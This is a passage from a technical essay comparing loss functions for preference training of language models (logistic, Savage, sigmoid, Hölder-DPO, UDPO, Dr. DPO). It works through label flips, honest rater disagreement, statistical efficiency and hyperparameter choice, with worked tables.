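| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The logistic loss gives such votes nearly the maximum weight.

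Their influence was still tiny in absolute terms. If a model has played 5,000 matches with a 75% chance of winning each, and its opponents' scores are held fixed, the curvature is 5,000 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 940. Removing two losses with a weight of 0.9 each then raises its score by about 0.002, which raises its chance of beating an equal model by about 0.05 percentage points. Two votes can decide first place only if the leaders are almost tied, and Huang and colleagues find that closer scores make a ranking more fragile.

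A redescending loss would give those two votes less weight, but it would not make a near-tie secure. Removing four defeats by equally strong opponents, each with a weight of 0.5, would have moved the score slightly further than removing those two votes did.

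## What is lost when misfitted comparisons are discounted

Discounting misfitted pairs often helped in the experiments with flipped labels, but it discards information when a label is correct or reflects an honest disagreement. The size of this loss varies a lot between methods, and part of the loss that appears to come from a redescending curve has a different cause.

### What each loss estimates when raters disagree

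Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B and nobody makes a mistake. With many labels, the average loss at a margin of $m$ in favour of A is $0.7 f(m) + 0.3 f(-m)$. At the best margin the two groups pull equally hard:

$$0.7\,w(m) = 0.3\,w(-m), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{w(-m)}{w(m)} = \frac{7}{3}.$$

This is the same ratio that gave the number of clean pairs one flip cancels. For the logistic loss it equals $e^m$, so the best margin is $\log(7/3) = 0.85$. The Savage loss has $w(m) = 2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)^2$, and its ratio is also $e^m$. For the exponential loss the ratio is $e^{2m}$, which halves the margin to 0.42. The squared loss gives $(1+m)/(1-m) = 7/3$ and a margin of 0.4. For UDPO with $a = 0.25$, an assumed flip rate of 20%, the equation is

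$$\frac{e^m + 0.25}{1 + 0.25\,e^m} = \frac{7}{3},$$

so $e^m = 5$ and the margin is 1.61. The hinge has a corner, so we compare slopes instead. Its average loss is $1 - 0.4m$ for margins between −1 and 1 and $0.3(1+m)$ above 1, which puts the minimum at 1.

The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 2$ have a ratio of 1 at every margin, so no margin solves the equation. The majority's comparisons always raise the margin more than the minority's lower it, and the margin grows without limit.

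The last two columns of the table show how often a fully trained DPO-style model would choose A over B if the reference model were neutral between them.

| Loss | Best margin | A's share, $\beta = 1$ | A's share, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.40 | 60% | 98.2% |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 60% | 98.6% |
| Logistic, Savage | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% |
| Hinge | 1 | 73% | 99.995% |
| UDPO, $a = 0.25$ | 1.61 | 83% | over 99.999% |
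| Sigmoid, Hölder-DPO ($\gamma = 2$) | unbounded | 100% | 100% |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, give the exact definition of a proper loss. If the true probability is $p$, no reported probability $q$ may have a lower expected loss than $p$ itself. For the Savage loss, with $q = \sigma(m)$, the expected loss is

$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2.$$

The expected Savage loss has slope $2(q-p)$ in $q$, which is zero only at $q = p$. The Savage loss, which is Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 1$, is therefore proper as well as redescending, so a developer can reject badly misfitted pairs and still learn how divided people are. Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 2$ is also both redescending and proper. Its ratio is $e^{m/2}$, so halving its fitted margin gives the margin that the logistic loss would fit.

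If a loss is immune to random flips at an unknown rate, the preference probabilities can't be recovered from its margins. Flips at a rate of 20% turn a 70–30 split into 62–38, which is indistinguishable from a 62–38 split without flips. An immune loss must therefore give the 70–30 and 62–38 splits the same margin, so the margin can't identify either probability. This holds for any $f$. The Savage loss preserves the probabilities because flips shrink its estimated margin, here from 0.85 to 0.49.

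Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly decreasing $f$, convex or not, there is a strictly proper loss that contains it. This removes convexity as a requirement, but it does not show that a given non-convex loss preserves probabilities. A proper loss for two outcomes has two parts, one for when A wins and one for when B wins, and the theorem guarantees only that $f$ can be one of them. Preference training uses $f$ for both. Let $q$ be the model's probability for A. The sigmoid loss is $q$ when B wins, and a proper loss would pair that with $q - \log q$ when A wins, but training uses $1-q$. The sigmoid loss therefore meets the theorem's conditions and still turns a 70% majority into certainty. The Savage loss is $q^2$ when B wins, and its proper partner is $(1-q)^2$, which is what training uses, so it preserves probabilities.

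### When a correct ranking is enough

Every loss in the table meets a weaker condition, classification calibration, which means that its best margin always has the sign of the majority's preference. Nishimori and colleagues argue that this condition is all a preference loss needs, because a reward model that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve the language model.

Their proof for direct training is short. Let $R$ be the true reward of a response and let $W$ be its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of $W$ over the reference model's responses is 1, so the gain in expected reward is

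$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[RW] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R] = \text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(R, W).$$

If $W$ ranks responses as $R$ does, the two rise together and the covariance is positive. The argument holds only if $W$ ranks every pair of responses correctly, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not fully extend to finite datasets.

The theorem also guarantees only an improvement over the reference model, which is a weak guarantee. If B has a true reward of 0 and A has a true reward of 0.85, 70% of raters prefer A. A reference model that chooses A and B equally often has an expected reward of 0.42. A model that always answers A gets 0.85, consistent with the theorem. But RLHF also penalises drift from the reference model, and with $\beta = 1$ the penalty for always answering A is $\log 2 = 0.69$. That leaves a score of 0.15, which is worse than not training. The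 best model answers A 70% of the time and scores 0.51 after the penalty.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a fully certain model and the optimum both score 0.778, because a small $\beta$ already makes the ideal model nearly certain. At the values of $\beta$ common in DPO, a ranking-only loss can therefore do little harm between two responses like these. It can do much more harm if a developer chose a large $\beta$ to keep outputs varied, perhaps to preserve minority preferences.

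Stopping training early also preserves some of the information. Under the sigmoid loss, with plain gradient descent and constant leverage, a 70–30 pair has a margin of 1.03 when a unanimous pair reaches 2, and 5.05 when the unanimous pair reaches 6. The size of the margin then depends on the length of training as well as on what people want. That is harmless if the developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several responses, but it matters if the developer adds two rewards, say for helpfulness and safety, because the sum depends on their sizes.

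A ranking-only loss still partly reflects the split. If a share $s$ prefers A, the average sigmoid loss is $s - (2s-1)\,\sigma(m)$. When two pairs require conflicting parameter values, a 99–1 pair therefore counts 49 times as much as a 51–49 pair. I think this is the best reply to the worry about lost probabilities, though it applies only to the ranking the model learns and not to its confidence.

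### How many more comparisons a redescending loss needs

Even a redescending loss that estimates the right thing uses honest labels less efficiently. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times one feature, the true $\theta$ is 1, and the difference $x$ in that feature between the two responses is equally often 1 or 3. All labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ comparisons, the variance of the estimate is about $V/n$, where

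$$V = \frac{\text{average squared pull}}{(\text{average curvature})^2}.$$

Write $v = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(-x)$, which is 0.197 at $x = 1$ and 0.045 at $x = 3$. For the logistic loss, the average squared pull and the average curvature both equal $\mathbb{E}[v x^2] = 0.302$, so $V = 1/0.302 = 3.32$. For the Savage loss, the squared pull averages $4\,\mathbb{E}[v^3x^2]$ and the curvature averages $2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2x^2]$, so

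$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v^3 x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[v^2 x^2]^2} = \frac{0.004215}{0.000813} = 5.18.$$

The same calculation works for the exponential loss and for Dr. DPO, after rescaling their estimates to the logistic scale.

| Loss | $V$ | Comparisons needed, relative to logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.32 | 1 |
| Exponential | 3.60 | 1.09 |
| Savage | 5.18 | 1.56 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 6.63 | 2.00 |

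On clean data in this example, giving misfitted pairs too much weight loses much less efficiency than giving them too little. The Savage loss underweights the clear-cut pairs. Those with $x = 3$ contribute 67% of the curvature under the logistic loss but 32% under the Savage loss. If every pair had the same $x$, no pairs would be underweighted relative to others, and no efficiency would be lost.

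The table omits the sigmoid loss because its estimate of $\theta$ is infinite on these data. UDPO's estimate is finite but wrong if the developer expects flips that never happened. With $a = 0.25$, it converges to about 2.2 instead of 1.

If 5% of the labels flip at random, the logistic estimate converges to 0.79 and the Savage estimate to 0.82. The Savage estimate is then less biased but still more variable, and its mean squared error is the smaller of the two once there are more than about 110 comparisons. This threshold is for a single parameter. A language model learns thousands of distinctions from one dataset, and the dataset may contain only a few relevant pairs for many of them.

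Convex losses are not always the most efficient. Loh points out that when measurement errors are heavy-tailed, the likelihood can be non-convex. The Cauchy loss, whose influence curve falls towards zero, is the likelihood for one such distribution and is therefore efficient for it. UDPO is justified in the same way when its flip rate is correct.

The language-model tests by Nishimori and colleagues don't measure how much a redescending loss hurts performance on clean labels, because even the labels without added flips probably contained errors.

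### Models that start out wrong

A redescending loss cannot be convex in the margin, and its curve is nearly flat where the model is most wrong. The table shows how long a correctly labelled pair takes to rise from a negative margin to zero, relative to the time under the logistic loss. These times apply to plain gradient descent with constant leverage and curves scaled to equal height at zero.

| Loss | Starting at −2 | Starting at −6 |
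|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 |
| UDPO, $a = 0.25$ | 1.4 | 12 |
| Savage | 1.4 | 15 |
| Sigmoid | 2.0 | 30 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 3.0 | 1,500 |
| Ramp | never | never |

For a pair that starts at −2, the delay is modest except with the ramp. A pair that starts at −6 would take so long to move under Hölder-DPO that in practice it stays there unless similar pairs move it. AdamW enlarges small gradients, but it does so for each parameter, not each pair, so it can't restore the influence of a few discounted pairs among thousands of others.

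DPO training starts at a margin of zero, so no comparison is in the flat region at first. Comparisons can start there when training a reward model, or in a second round of DPO training that keeps the old reference model.

With some settings a wrong start is worse than slow. For Hölder-DPO as Fujisawa and colleagues implement it,

$$\frac{w(-m)}{w(m)} = e^{(2-\gamma)m}.$$

When $\gamma$ is above 2, this ratio grows as the margin becomes more negative, so the more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more the labels that match its ranking outweigh the others. In the 70–30 split with $\gamma = 6$, if A's margin is below −0.21, the labels from the 30% who prefer B contribute more to the gradient than those from the 70% who prefer A, and training moves the model towards B. At a margin of −1, the minority's labels contribute 23 times as much. The global optimum still favours A, so the loss is classification-calibrated,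 but gradient descent won't reach that optimum from such a margin. Dr. DPO has the same defect when $\beta'$ is below 1. In the film-review test, $\gamma = 6$ gave the highest reward of the five values tried, which suggests that starting from a margin of zero was good enough on that task.

The Savage loss has no such trap if the labels are honest and the reward is linear in its parameters. Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameters and $x$ the difference in features between the two responses. Averaged over the possible labels, a pair moves the parameters in the direction

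$$\big[\sigma(\theta_0^\top x) - \sigma(\theta^\top x)\big]\,x,$$

times a positive number. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the dot product of this step with $\theta_0 - \theta$ is never negative. On average, then, no pair moves the model away from the truth, however wrong the model is. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) proves a version for finite datasets. It studies linear classifiers trained on the squared error of a sigmoid prediction, which is the same function as the Savage loss, and shows that under its assumptions the loss has a single local minimum within a large ball. Non-convexity on its own is therefore a weak objection.

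Flipped pairs with high leverage can still create a false minimum, and then Loh's remedy of starting from a convex fit may fail. Her guarantee requires the convex fit to be within a fixed distance of the truth. In the earlier example with 100 correct pairs and one flipped pair with 200 times the leverage, the logistic estimate was −0.005. Minimizing the Savage loss from that starting point gives an estimate of about −0.004, which ranks all 100 correct pairs wrongly.

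### Choosing the settings without clean labels

Most redescending losses add a setting that determines how readily they reject a label. Fujisawa and colleagues say their results with $\gamma = 2$ make extensive tuning unnecessary, but they list as a limitation that the best value may vary between tasks. The choice of $\gamma$ also changes what the loss estimates. On the 70–30 split, the best margin is 0.85 at $\gamma = 1$, 1.69 at 1.5 and infinite at 2. A developer who tunes $\gamma$ for robustness is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the model learns probabilities.

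UDPO has a similar problem. If a developer sets $a$ high, as Wang and colleagues advise, and allows for 40% flips, UDPO will treat our 30% minority entirely as error.

The held-out comparisons one would naturally use to choose among settings also contain flips. Suppose everyone agrees on every pair and 20% of the held-out labels are wrong. A model that ranks all pairs correctly with a margin of 6 has an average logistic loss of 1.20, while a model with margins of 1.39 has a loss of 0.50. Choosing by held-out loss therefore selects the second model, whose margins reflect the 20% flip rate.

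Ranking accuracy is a safer measure. If a model's true accuracy is $A$, its expected accuracy on labels with a random flip rate of $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$, which puts models in the right order. But the differences between models shrink, so detecting a given difference takes roughly 2.8 times as many held-out pairs at 20% flips and about 25 times as many at 40%. Accuracy also fails if the errors are systematic. When annotators favour long answers in both the training and held-out sets, the setting that best reproduces their bias will score highest. Accuracy only tests the ranking, so it can't show whether the model's probabilities are right.

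Another option is to estimate the flip rate together with the reward. In the example with $x$ equal to 1 or 3, suppose that 10% of labels flip at random. If the developer knows the rate, the likelihood that UDPO uses has $V = 9.4$. If the developer must estimate the rate from the same labels, $V$ rises to 47.5, so the same precision takes about five times as many comparisons. The estimate also depends on the Bradley-Terry model having exactly the right shape, because only that shape distinguishes a flipped label from an honest disagreement.

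Checking a sample by hand takes far fewer resources. If reviewers could reliably recognise wrong labels, they could estimate a 20% flip rate to within about four percentage points from 400 randomly chosen pairs. They could also see whether the errors cluster in particular kinds of pairs, which no single value of $a$ or $\gamma$ can express. But a reviewer who marks unusual preferences as mistakes would count minority opinions in the flip rate. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness also treats minority opinions as noise, and that this is inappropriate where the task is to represent a range of views.
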